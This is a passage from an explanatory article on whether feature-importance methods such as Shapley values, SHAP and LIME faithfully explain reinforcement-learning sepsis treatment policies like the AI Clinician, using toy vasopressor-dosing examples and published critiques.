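| Lactate, then blood pressure | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

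The two values add up to the recommended dose of 0.2. The dose would fall by 0.1 if lactate were normal and by the full 0.2 if blood pressure were normal. These reductions are easy to confuse with the Shapley values, which differ because the extra 0.1 for high lactate requires both abnormalities and the calculation splits it equally between them.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies four conditions:

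- The values add up to the difference between the output and the reference.
- Features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- A feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified several existing explanation methods in one framework, SHAP, and showed that only Shapley values have a similar set of desirable properties within it. Their proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v is still open and affects the result.

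That choice arises because a policy needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the "unknown" ones. It usually uses values from other patients and averages the outputs, which makes the average recommendation the reference. If the four combinations in the toy example are equally common, that average is 0.075. The same patient's Shapley values become 0.0875 for blood pressure and 0.0375 for lactate, which add up to 0.125, the amount by which the dose exceeds the average. The policy, patient and dose are unchanged, but the chart now explains why this patient gets more than the average dose rather than why the patient gets any drug at all. The software can also use values only from patients who share the known values, which makes a difference when features are correlated.

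Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The AI Clinician's 48 features form about 281 trillion sets, so software has to approximate, for instance by sampling some of the sets.

### Explaining the action, its probability or its Q-value

A model that predicts mortality has one obvious output to explain, but a treatment policy has several: the recommended dose, the probability of recommending it, its Q-value, and the difference between its Q-value and that of another treatment.

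The dose itself works well as the quantity to explain when it is a single number, as in the toy policy. But the AI Clinician picks one of 25 dose combinations, and averaging combinations 7 and 12 does not produce a treatment. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek point out that Shapley values for such a policy should instead explain the probability of choosing a particular action.

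An invented example shows how much the choice of output can matter. Suppose that old age lowers every Q-value by 30, because older patients die more often whatever the treatment. Low blood pressure lowers the Q-value of giving no vasopressor by 20 and does not affect the Q-value of giving one. The reference patient is young with normal blood pressure, and the patient to be treated is old with low blood pressure.

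| Output explained | Reference patient | This patient | Due to age | Due to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of vasopressor | 70 | 40 | −30 | 0 |
| Q-value of no vasopressor | 80 | 30 | −30 | −20 |
| Gap (vasopressor minus none) | −10 | +10 | 0 | +20 |
| Probability of recommending vasopressor | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The policy recommends a vasopressor only because the patient's blood pressure is low. A chart explaining the vasopressor's Q-value would show only age, so a doctor might wrongly conclude that the policy based its recommendation on the patient's age. A chart explaining the difference between the two treatments' Q-values would correctly show blood pressure, because age affects both Q-values equally and cancels out.

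The probability also identifies the right feature but doesn't show how close the decision was. If low blood pressure had lowered the second Q-value by 10.1 instead of 20, the gap would have been only 0.1, but the last row would be the same.

Beechey and colleagues found similar mismatches in simple games. In one, a player on a small grid should always move north, whatever its position. Shapley values for the Q-value still gave the vertical coordinate an importance of −0.5 on one square, because that coordinate helps predict how many moves remain. The opposite happened in a game of tic-tac-toe in which the player had to block the opponent. All nine squares got zero importance, including the two that made the block necessary, because a perfect player always drew against this opponent and so the predicted result was the same in every position. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to policies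 or value estimates without working out what the results meant.

### Shapley methods built for reinforcement learning

Even a correct explanation of an action does not show whether a feature helped the policy do well. Beechey and colleagues imagine a car at a junction where both routes are equally short. The car turns left if it detects a road sign and right if it does not, so the sign fully determines the turn but does not affect the length of the journey. Similarly, a laboratory value could determine which of two equally good doses a policy recommends.

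Their method, SVERL-P, measures contributions to performance, meaning the total reward that the policy can expect. In its local form, it works as follows:

1. Hide some of the features in the current state.
2. Find all the states that match the features still visible, and average the policy's action probabilities over them, counting a state more if the policy reaches it more often.
3. Estimate the expected reward if the policy acts on this average now and sees everything again in other states.
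4. Repeat for every set of features and combine the results with the Shapley formula.

The global form hides the features in every state. For a policy rewarded for survival, the local result for lactate would be how much it contributes to the patient's expected survival by influencing the dose the policy chooses now.

In another grid game, the horizontal coordinate contributed more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but both contributed equally to performance because the horizontal coordinate also made the worst move more likely. A feature's contribution can also be negative. When a simulated taxi had not yet collected its passenger, giving the policy only the destination made performance worse, because the taxi became more likely to drive there empty.

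Beechey and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things to explain: *behaviour* (which action the policy takes), *outcomes* (what reward follows) and *predictions* (what reward someone expects). A feature-importance chart for a Q-value explains a prediction. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, the chart could accurately show which measurements produced the high Q-value, even though that value was probably far too high.

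An explanation of outcomes would be more useful for safety but is much harder to obtain, because each combination of a state and a set of hidden features requires its own estimate of expected reward. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, made this more practical with FastSVERL, which trains models to estimate the Shapley values for all states together. FastSVERL can learn from another decision-maker's data, as hospital records would require. But as they acknowledge, such data may contain few or no examples of the behaviour that step 3 has to evaluate. Applying the method to sepsis records would therefore raise the same difficulty as judging a policy from doctors' decisions.

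Later work has extended these methods but has not brought them into clinical use. *BXRL* (2026) notes that the original SVERL-P paper tested only small problems with exact solutions and did not test neural networks. It also notes that a feature can strongly affect what happens next and still receive a score of zero if knowing it does not improve the decision. Age in the example above would be such a feature.

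Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, combined Shapley values with surrogates for policies that have many possible actions. They ran game-playing neural networks for 1,000 episodes per game, recorded each state and action, and fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to the records. Decision trees generally performed best. One policy for Ms. Pac-Man always chose the same action, so its Shapley values were close to zero for every feature. A treatment policy that recommended the same dose to everyone would also have Shapley values close to zero, even if the dose was dangerous.

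### Related explanations

Designers can show clinicians other information about a recommendation, alongside feature importance or in place of it.

Software can estimate how the policy or its Q-values would change without a given patient's record, and display the most influential patients. For the woman recovering from bypass surgery, this could have shown the doctor the six survivors whose records led to the recommended dose.

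**Differences between Q-values.** The AI Clinician Explorer can show five possible treatments ranked by Q-value and coloured by how often doctors chose each one. Its designers added this partly because the policy often gave several treatments similar values, which a single recommended dose would hide.

**Predicted mortality.** The Explorer also displays the death rate among past patients in the same state. To convert expected rewards into mortality, Tan and colleagues grouped past stays by the average Q-value of the doctors' decisions and counted the deaths in each group. They used the conversion to compare policies, but a bedside screen could use it to express a Q-value in more familiar terms. Both figures come from patients whom doctors treated, so neither directly measures outcomes under the policy's treatment.

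**Attention weights.** Abdul Rahman and colleagues' sepsis policy is a transformer, a neural network that uses attention weights to control how much each earlier input contributes to a calculation. They warn that raw weights are a noisy guide to relevance, so their heatmaps combine each weight with its gradient, a measure of how strongly the output responds to a small change in that weight. The software discards negative results, averages the rest over the network's parallel attention units, and adds the averages layer by layer.

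*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model writes a justification for the policy's recommendation, using the clinical context and retrieved expert knowledge. A doctor can read this text more easily than a chart, but the language model can write a medically sensible argument for a dose that the policy chose for another reason.

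### Matching explanations to a clinician's questions

A doctor who doubts a recommendation may want to know why the policy chose this dose, why it did not choose another, and what will happen if the doctor refuses. Each question requires a different calculation.

| Question | Closest available output | What the doctor needs to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Why this dose? | Shapley values for the dose or its probability | Which reference the software used |
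| Why not another dose? | Shapley values for the gap between two Q-values | Whether both Q-values have enough data behind them |
| What if I refuse? | Q-value of the doctor's own choice | What treatment it assumes afterwards |

The AI Clinician Explorer's feature chart only partly answers the first question, because it explains the patient's state but not the dose. To answer the second question, the software needs the doctor's alternative as an input, because the features that favour a vasopressor over no treatment may differ from those that favour a high dose over a low one.

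Feature importance cannot answer the third question. A doctor who knows that high lactate raised the recommended dose still does not know what a lower dose would do to the patient. The Q-value of the doctor's choice comes closer, but its definition assumes that the doctor follows the policy from the next time step onwards. A doctor who refuses a vasopressor at eight o'clock because the policy seems unreliable is unlikely to accept its advice at noon. For that doctor, the death rate among past patients in the same state may be more relevant, since those patients received ordinary care throughout. But that rate averages over all the treatments those patients received, including the one this doctor refused.

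## Whether the explanation reports what the policy uses

The argument for explanations starts from the premise that a feature-importance chart is faithful, meaning that it shows what the policy used. Experiments and proofs give good reasons to doubt this for the standard methods. Sometimes the calculation goes wrong, but often it is correct and answers a different question from the one the doctor is asking.

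Doctors usually want to know whether the recommendation would change if one measurement were different. If a nurse may have mislabelled a blood sample, for example, the doctor needs to know whether the recommended dose depends on the lactate result. A chart faithful in this sense gives lactate no importance if the policy would recommend the same dose at any lactate level.

### Tests of faithfulness

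Researchers test explanations in several ways:

- They build a model with a known rule and check whether the explanation recovers it.
- They replace the top-ranked features with average values, one after another, and measure how quickly the output changes.
- They delete the top-ranked features from the data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs.
- They use the explanation to predict how the output will respond to a change in one feature, then make the change and compare.

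Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that nobody knows the true rule for most of the complex models people want explained. Retraining has a different weakness, which is that it produces a new model. A policy retrained without lactate may get the same information from other measurements, even if the original relied heavily on lactate. The last test comes closest to the doctor's question.

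These tests do not point to one best method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that studies using the same benchmarks disagreed about which method is most faithful. Who runs the test also matters. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that a developer can build a model to hide what it uses from such explanations.

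Asking doctors whether a chart looks sensible measures its plausibility, not whether it reports what the policy uses, and improving either property can worsen the other. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, penalise explanations that conflict with medical knowledge, which can make an explanation less accurate about what the dosing model used.

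### Surrogates that miss the unusual cases

A surrogate model can imitate a policy well on average and still fail on the recommendations that most need checking. Suppose a policy recommends the doctors' usual treatment for 95 patients in 100 and something unusual for the other 5. A surrogate that has learned only the usual practice agrees with the policy for the 95. For the other 5, the software computes feature importance for a treatment that the policy did not recommend. The doctor then sees an unusual recommendation accompanied by sensible reasons for the usual treatment.

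Developers can guard against this by measuring agreement between the surrogate and the policy separately for unusual recommendations. The software can also hide the chart whenever the two disagree about the current patient.

Overall accuracy is even less informative for the AI Clinician Explorer, where each surrogate is a classifier for one of 750 patient states. If the states were equally common, a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 99.87% of the time. The relevant measure is each classifier's sensitivity, the share of patients in its state that it correctly identifies.

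*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports that, for the Explorer, combining XGBoost with Shapley values gave simpler and more "clinically sensible" charts than other classifiers or explanation techniques. Preferring such charts is reasonable in a study of how clinicians respond to them, but it favours plausibility. If the policy had grouped patients in a medically strange way, a strange chart might have been the faithful one.

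### A feature that the policy never reads

Correlated measurements cause problems even when the software explains the policy itself and makes no errors. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor at 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute if blood pressure is low and none otherwise. The policy does not use lactate. Half of all patients have low blood pressure, compared with 90% of patients with high lactate.

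To calculate Shapley values for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, software has to compute the average recommendation when only some of the features are known. It can either account for the correlation between blood pressure and lactate or treat them as independent.

| Known features | Average dose, correlation respected | Average dose, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
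| Low blood pressure | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High lactate | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two versions differ only when lactate alone is known. The version that respects the correlation averages over real patients with high lactate, 90% of whom receive 0.2. The version that breaks the correlation combines this patient's lactate with blood pressures from all patients, half of which are low.

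With the correlation respected, the averages over the two possible orders are:

blood pressure = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.06

lactate = ½ × (0.18 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.20) = 0.04

With the correlation broken, blood pressure gets 0.10 and lactate gets 0.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.04 shows that patients with high lactate get higher doses than average, while the zero shows that changing the lactate reading would never change the dose. A doctor worried about a mislabelled sample needs the zero, because the 0.04 might lead them to delay the drug to repeat a test that cannot affect the recommendation.

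Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a linear model on health-survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Shapley values that accounted for the correlations between features still gave body mass index some of the credit, which reduced the credit given to the other features.

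Kumar and colleagues argued that either version creates serious problems. Chen and colleagues replied that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one test, they let loan applicants reset their top-ranked features to average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings that broke the correlation, because those rankings picked features that the model used. In another test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and rankings that preserved the correlation identified more of the 40.

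A doctor checking a recommendation is in the first situation, so the chart should use the version that breaks the correlation. The other version is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a policy indirectly depends on something it was never given as an input, such as a patient's ethnicity. A doctor cannot tell from the label "SHAP" which version is on the screen. Kumar and colleagues list KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm, among those that break the correlation, while TreeSHAP, for decision trees, comes in both versions.

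Respecting the correlation also has the odd effect that duplicating a feature can change the importance scores. In the earlier toy policy, where the dose depended on both measurements, blood pressure received 0.0875 and lactate 0.0375. If the record contains blood pressure twice, from an arm cuff and an arterial line, and the readings always agree, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives each of the three features 0.0417. Each blood pressure reading now scores the same as lactate, though blood pressure scored more than twice as high before and every patient still gets the same dose.

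*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes dividing the credit according to which features cause which. For the policy that never reads lactate, lactate's credit depends on the physiology. If infection both raises lactate and lowers blood pressure, and neither affects the other, lactate gets 0. If each affects the other, it gets 0.04 again. The method makes the causal assumption explicit, but someone still has to supply it, and a doctor who disagreed with it would read the chart differently.

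### Patients who could not exist

Breaking the correlation creates its own problem, because the software has to run the policy on combinations of values that no patient could have. Suppose a policy receives heart rate, systolic blood pressure and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. A patient with a heart rate of 120 and a pressure of 80 has an index of 1.5. If the software replaces only the pressure, using another patient's value of 120, the index is still 1.5 when it should be 1.0.

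A neural network returns a recommendation even for a patient whose combination of feature values is impossible. Its training data contained no similar case, so the recommendation is close to arbitrary, but it still counts toward the average shown in the feature-importance chart. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is the product of two others. They also cite work showing that permutation importance is highly sensitive to how a model behaves on such cases.

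Software can recalculate the shock index whenever it changes the blood pressure, because the formula is known. No formula links lactate to blood pressure, so the software would have to use the same records that trained the policy to estimate which combinations are realistic. Those estimates are least reliable for types of patients who are rare in the records.

### The choice of reference patient

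The reference behind a Shapley value can even decide whether a feature appears to raise or lower the dose. For a linear model with the correlation broken, Chen and colleagues give a simple formula:

importance of a feature = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

Suppose a policy raises the vasopressor dose by 0.01 for each point blood pressure falls, and the patient's pressure is 60. If the explanation compares this patient with all intensive care patients, whose average pressure is 75, blood pressure's contribution to the dose is −0.01 × (60 − 75) = +0.15. If it compares the patient with patients in septic shock, whose average is 55, the contribution is −0.01 × (60 − 55) = −0.05. The first chart therefore shows blood pressure raising the dose, while the second shows it lowering the dose. Both are correct, but a doctor can interpret them only if the screen states which patients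 were used for comparison.

The reference recommendation may also be one the policy never makes. In the lactate example, the average dose is 0.1, but the policy recommends only 0 or 0.2. Kumar and colleagues object that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, and an average that never occurs is a poor alternative to compare against.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) measured how the choice of reference case affects the results of integrated gradients. This method moves in a straight line from the reference case to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A reference with every feature at its minimum generally gave better results than one with every feature at its average. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that users could not have known this in advance without detailed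 knowledge of the data and the model.

### Small changes and retraining

Two patients with almost identical measurements can receive very different charts. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LIME and SHAP gave unstable explanations. The difference is a fault if the policy treats both patients the same way for the same reasons. But some policies' recommendations change abruptly. If a policy starts a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is below 65, patients at 64 and 66 get different recommendations, and faithful charts for them have to differ too. The AI Clinician's recommendations also change abruptly whenever a small change in measurements moves a patient into another state.

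Smoothing the charts would therefore make them look more reliable while hiding an erratic policy. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof of a similar conflict for methods, including SHAP, whose explanations change continuously with the patient's values. Near a point where the model's decision switches, these methods can indicate the wrong direction in which to change a feature.

A ranking can also change when developers retrain a model on the same data with a different random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that if features are correlated and interchangeable, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

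- It is faithful to each model.
- It stays the same after retraining.
- It puts every feature in order.

When two features are interchangeable, some equally good models rely more on one and some rely more on the other, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change with the model. The only way to keep the ranking stable is to report a tie. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their importance values and reporting ties where the order is unclear. The average is useful to a developer who wants to know what such models generally rely on, but it may be wrong about the one policy whose recommendation a doctor is looking at.

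### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They compared the top features, their order and whether each one raised or lowered the output, and mostly ignored the importance values, which are on different scales.

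Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these comparisons. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that appear in the same position in both. If one method lists blood pressure, lactate and urine output, and another lists lactate, blood pressure and age, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero.

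They then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 for that study, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found similar disagreement on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The designers of the AI Clinician Explorer, who worked with intensive care data, also warn that the choice of technique can greatly affect what people conclude from a chart.

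Data scientists have no established way to settle conflicts between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 of them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A clinician who sees only one explanation does not know there is a conflict.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is unfaithful. LIME and Shapley values gave different numbers for the toy policy because they define importance differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question of which explanation is correct often has no answer until someone specifies the reference and what it means for a feature to be absent, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Two methods that test the same impossible patients can also make the same mistake, so agreement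 does not prove faithfulness.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what certain kinds of explanation can show about a model's behaviour near a particular patient. Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's importance depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME is not covered.

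Suppose a doctor uses the importance of blood pressure to judge whether the recommended dose would rise or fall if the pressure were slightly higher. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising a policy whose dose would rise the sensitivity, and the guaranteed chance of recognising one whose dose would fall the specificity. The theorem states:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each and also reaches 1, so no way of reading the chart is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

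Two policies can give a feature the same Shapley value but respond to changes in it in opposite ways. For example, if two policies depend only on blood pressure, and both recommend 0.2 for a patient and 0.1 on average, blood pressure has a Shapley value of 0.1 in both. But for patients with similar blood pressure, one policy could raise the dose as pressure rises while the other lowers it, as long as their recommendations for other patients keep both averages at 0.1. The two charts would be identical, so a clinician couldn't use them to tell which policy is in use. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a pair exists for any importance value and any two kinds of local behaviour.

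The theorem assumes that the policy could be any member of a flexible family of models, which includes reasonably large neural networks but not linear models. It also assumes that the reference data include patients outside the small range of values in question. The guarantee is for the worst case, so a chart may still be informative about many of the policies that developers actually train.

A doctor also knows more than the chart shows. Most doctors would assume that the policy lowers the vasopressor dose as blood pressure rises. That is true of a sensible policy, but whether the policy is sensible is what they are supposed to be checking.

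To test whether explanations work better on real models than in the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were image collections. They used each explanation to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, then checked by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which describe only the model's behaviour near the input being explained, sometimes did much better on the tables but also failed in many cases.

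None of these networks recommended treatments, so the results may not carry over fully to policies trained on hospital data, but they are still evidence against the idea that ordinary training avoids the problem. Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that a Shapley value only divides up the difference between the output and the average output, and was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. This defends the mathematics, but it doesn't justify using the chart to answer the doctor's question.

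### Zero importance for a decisive feature

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang show that Shapley values can be higher for irrelevant features than for relevant ones. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the output and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. All other features are irrelevant.

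One example from this line of work, adapted here to vasopressor doses, has four equally common kinds of patient:

| Recommended vasopressor | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Normal blood pressure | 0 | 0.20 |

A patient has low blood pressure and high lactate. Low blood pressure alone guarantees a dose of 0.15, and no change in lactate alone would alter it. Lactate is therefore irrelevant for this patient. The average dose is 0.125, and the Shapley calculation gives:

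| Order | Blood pressure adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then lactate | 0.15 − 0.125 = +0.025 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 |
| Lactate, then blood pressure | 0.15 − 0.175 = −0.025 | 0.175 − 0.125 = +0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | +0.025 |

The chart would show lactate as the only feature that mattered. The two features are uncorrelated, so neither way of handling correlation prevents the error.

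*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs. These proofs show that misleading rankings exist, but not how often a trained treatment policy would produce one.

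In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping Shapley's formula but applying it to a different quantity. A set of features scores 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, the formula then gives blood pressure 1 and lactate 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared this method, nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured the overlap between the two top-five feature lists on a scale where 0 means no overlap and identical lists score about 0.97. Average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.84 and was 0.2 on a set of heart scans. For the more complex models, the two methods mostly listed different features. But simple decision trees scored 0.7 and 0.84, so the researchers overstate the result when they describe it as essentially no correlation.

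How much of that difference is SHAP's error depends on whether one accepts their strict definition of relevance. A feature that nearly guarantees the dose gets credit only in combination with others that complete the guarantee. For complex models, nuSHAP also checks guarantees only against a sample of cases. If that sample were the hospital's past records, this patient might be the only one with a lactate of exactly 3.7. Lactate would then appear to guarantee the dose, because no other record could contradict it.

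### Rerunning the policy with changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. In their example, the user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features would move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This guarantee requires a limit on how abruptly the output can change. A policy that jumps from one dose to another has no such limit, so the runs could miss a jump that occurs only within a narrow range of feature values.

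Software can avoid that gap for a single measurement by trying every value the laboratory could report. Testing lactate from 0 to 30 in steps of 0.1 takes 301 runs, and each run of the AI Clinician only requires finding the patient's state and looking up the dose for that state. The screen could then show that the recommended dose stays the same at any lactate level, or that it drops to zero below 2.5. Testing combinations of measurements takes many more runs, since 48 features form 1,128 pairs.

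This method also creates combinations of values that no patient has, but these are the right ones to test when a sample is mislabelled. If only the lactate result is wrong, the policy did receive such a combination, and the doctor wants to know what it would have recommended with the correct result. But blood pressure, urine output and lactate will improve together as the patient recovers, so to predict how the dose will change during recovery, the software has to change them together, using a model of how patients recover.

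## What a faithful explanation leaves out

Even if a feature-importance chart showed exactly what the policy used, it would help clinicians catch harmful advice only if it looked different when the recommendation was harmful. Often it looks the same, because the chart describes how the policy arrived at a dose, while the harm depends on what that dose does to the patient.

### Two opposite policies with the same chart

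Policy A gives a vasopressor at 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute when blood pressure is low and none when it is high. Policy B does the reverse, so it leaves patients with low pressure untreated and raises pressure that is already high. Both policies use only blood pressure, and half of all patients have low pressure.

Shuffling the blood pressure readings gives about half the patients a different value, which changes their dose by 0.2 under either policy. Blood pressure therefore has a permutation importance of 0.1 for both policies, and every other feature has zero. Its mean absolute Shapley value is also 0.1 for both. The two global charts are identical, and both look sensible because blood pressure is the obvious measurement to use for this drug.

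Signed values for individual patients tell the policies apart:

| Patient | Dose under A | Due to blood pressure | Dose under B | Due to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| High blood pressure | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

A doctor could probably catch policy B without a chart, because giving no vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure is odd in itself. The sign of each feature's contribution is more useful when the dose looks ordinary. Suppose another policy recommends 0.2 for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate, against an average of 0.15. The chart shows that high lactate added 0.1 and low blood pressure subtracted 0.05. Only from the minus sign can the doctor tell that this policy responds to blood pressure backwards. Signed local charts help here, provided the reference patients are listed on the screen, since a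 different reference can also reverse a sign.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's charts

The AI Clinician's charts were global and unsigned, so they could not have distinguished policy A from policy B. Komorowski and colleagues still presented them as reassuring. They described the system's output in the abstract of their 2018 paper as "individualized and clinically interpretable treatment decisions". They wrote in the charts' caption that the policy relied mainly on "sensible clinical and biological parameters", but policy B also relies on a sensible parameter.

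Jeter and colleagues called this analysis "misleading at best". They objected, in part, that the charts for the doctors and the policy should have been almost identical, and that the differences came from randomness in training the random forests. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the charts should differ, because the doctors and the policy sometimes made different decisions about the same patient. They are right about that, since the policy recommended vasopressors almost twice as often as doctors gave them. But they did not report in their reply how much retraining the forest changes a chart, so it is unclear which differences are real.

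The main defence in the reply is that the charts compare the policy with the doctors. Unsigned charts can mislead even in that comparison, because the two charts would match perfectly if the doctors followed policy A and the computer had learned policy B.

The same exchange includes a disagreement that even a signed, local chart could not settle. Jeter and colleagues wrote that everyone would consider it harmful to give vasopressors to a patient with normal blood pressure, and that the AI Clinician might have learned to do so. Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody knows exactly when to start the drug, and that an early low dose may spare patients large volumes of fluid. They cited a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment improved control of shock, though they accepted that their model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions". If a chart truthfully showed that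 the policy recommended a vasopressor because of high lactate, despite normal blood pressure, the two groups would still disagree about whether this was a dangerous mistake or a promising strategy. Only evidence about patients' outcomes could settle the question.

### Errors learned from misleading records

Signed values also fail when the policy has learned a false pattern from its records. Imagine 200 patients with failing kidneys. Half of them are sicker than the others in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but do not record. The numbers who survive are:

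| Patients | Given a lot of fluid | Given little fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Less sick | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, a lot of fluid raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups. But doctors gave it mostly to the sicker patients, so in the combined records a lot of fluid appears to lower survival by 14 points. A policy that learns only from the combined records in the bottom row will recommend little fluid.

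If the policy gives less fluid to patients with poor kidney function, a faithful chart will show that their kidney function lowered the dose. Many doctors would accept that reason, because failing kidneys struggle to remove excess fluid. At another hospital, extra fluid might actually harm patients with poor kidney function, and a policy trained there could correctly make the same recommendation with the same chart.

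Jeter and colleagues suspected that the AI Clinician had learned to avoid good treatments in this way. A badly chosen reward can strengthen the effect. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis policy whose reward subtracted points for severe organ failure. This penalty made aggressive treatment of the sickest patients look even less worthwhile.

A sign sometimes exposes a false pattern because it contradicts medical knowledge, as when researchers found that having asthma raised a pneumonia model's predicted chance of survival. The false pattern in the kidney example would escape notice because it resembles a true one.

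### Importance, cause and benefit

A doctor reading a feature-importance chart can easily confuse what influenced the recommendation with what causes the patient's outcome, or with whether the treatment will help. In the kidney example, poor kidney function influenced the recommendation, but the unrecorded difference in severity explains most of the difference in survival. Among patients given a lot of fluid, 90% of the less sick survived, compared with only 50% of the sicker ones. More fluid would help, but the policy advised against it.

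Feature importance shows only which inputs moved the recommendation. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support systems, warns that clinicians may mistake explanations based on correlations for statements about causes. High lactate, for example, can raise a recommended dose because it is a sign of poor circulation, but that doesn't mean the lactate itself endangers the patient or that the drug will improve circulation.

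Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they accept that explanation techniques are generally not evidence about the effects of treatment, and that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. A treatment policy's Q-values are supposed to be causal estimates of what happens after a treatment. They are correct only if the records contain the reasons doctors treated some patients differently from others, and the kidney records lacked those reasons.

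A doctor also can't easily check afterwards whether the recommended dose helped. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* notes that decisions about fluid and vasopressors strongly affect sepsis patients on average, but their effect on an individual's outcome is "largely unknowable". A patient who received the recommended dose and survived might also have survived without it. Doctors therefore get little feedback to teach them which feature-importance charts accompany bad advice.

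### Facts the policy never received

A feature-importance chart cannot show a fact that is missing from the policy's inputs, such as that the patient has a tumour. Two patients with identical inputs get the same recommended dose and the same chart, even if that dose would harm only one of them.

A faithful explanation can leave out something as simple as whether a measurement is rising or falling. The AI Clinician summarises each four-hour step and bases its recommendation on that step alone. During one step, a patient's mean blood pressure might fall steadily from 85 to 55 while another's rises from 55 to 85, so that both average 70. If everything else in their records matched, both patients would get the same recommended dose and the same feature-importance chart, although the first patient's pressure is already below the recommended minimum of 65 and still falling.

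Jeter and colleagues argued that four-hour summaries severely limit the system's ability to detect and respond to rapid deterioration. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the interval was coarse and described it as an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes. A shorter interval would reduce this problem but would not supply other missing facts, such as the results of a scan.

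When a policy gives bad advice because it never received a relevant fact, a complete list of its inputs is more useful than a chart of its top five features, because a doctor can check whether the fact is on the list. If the chart does not show a recent operation, the policy may have received that fact and given it little weight, or may never have received it.

### The right feature and the wrong dose

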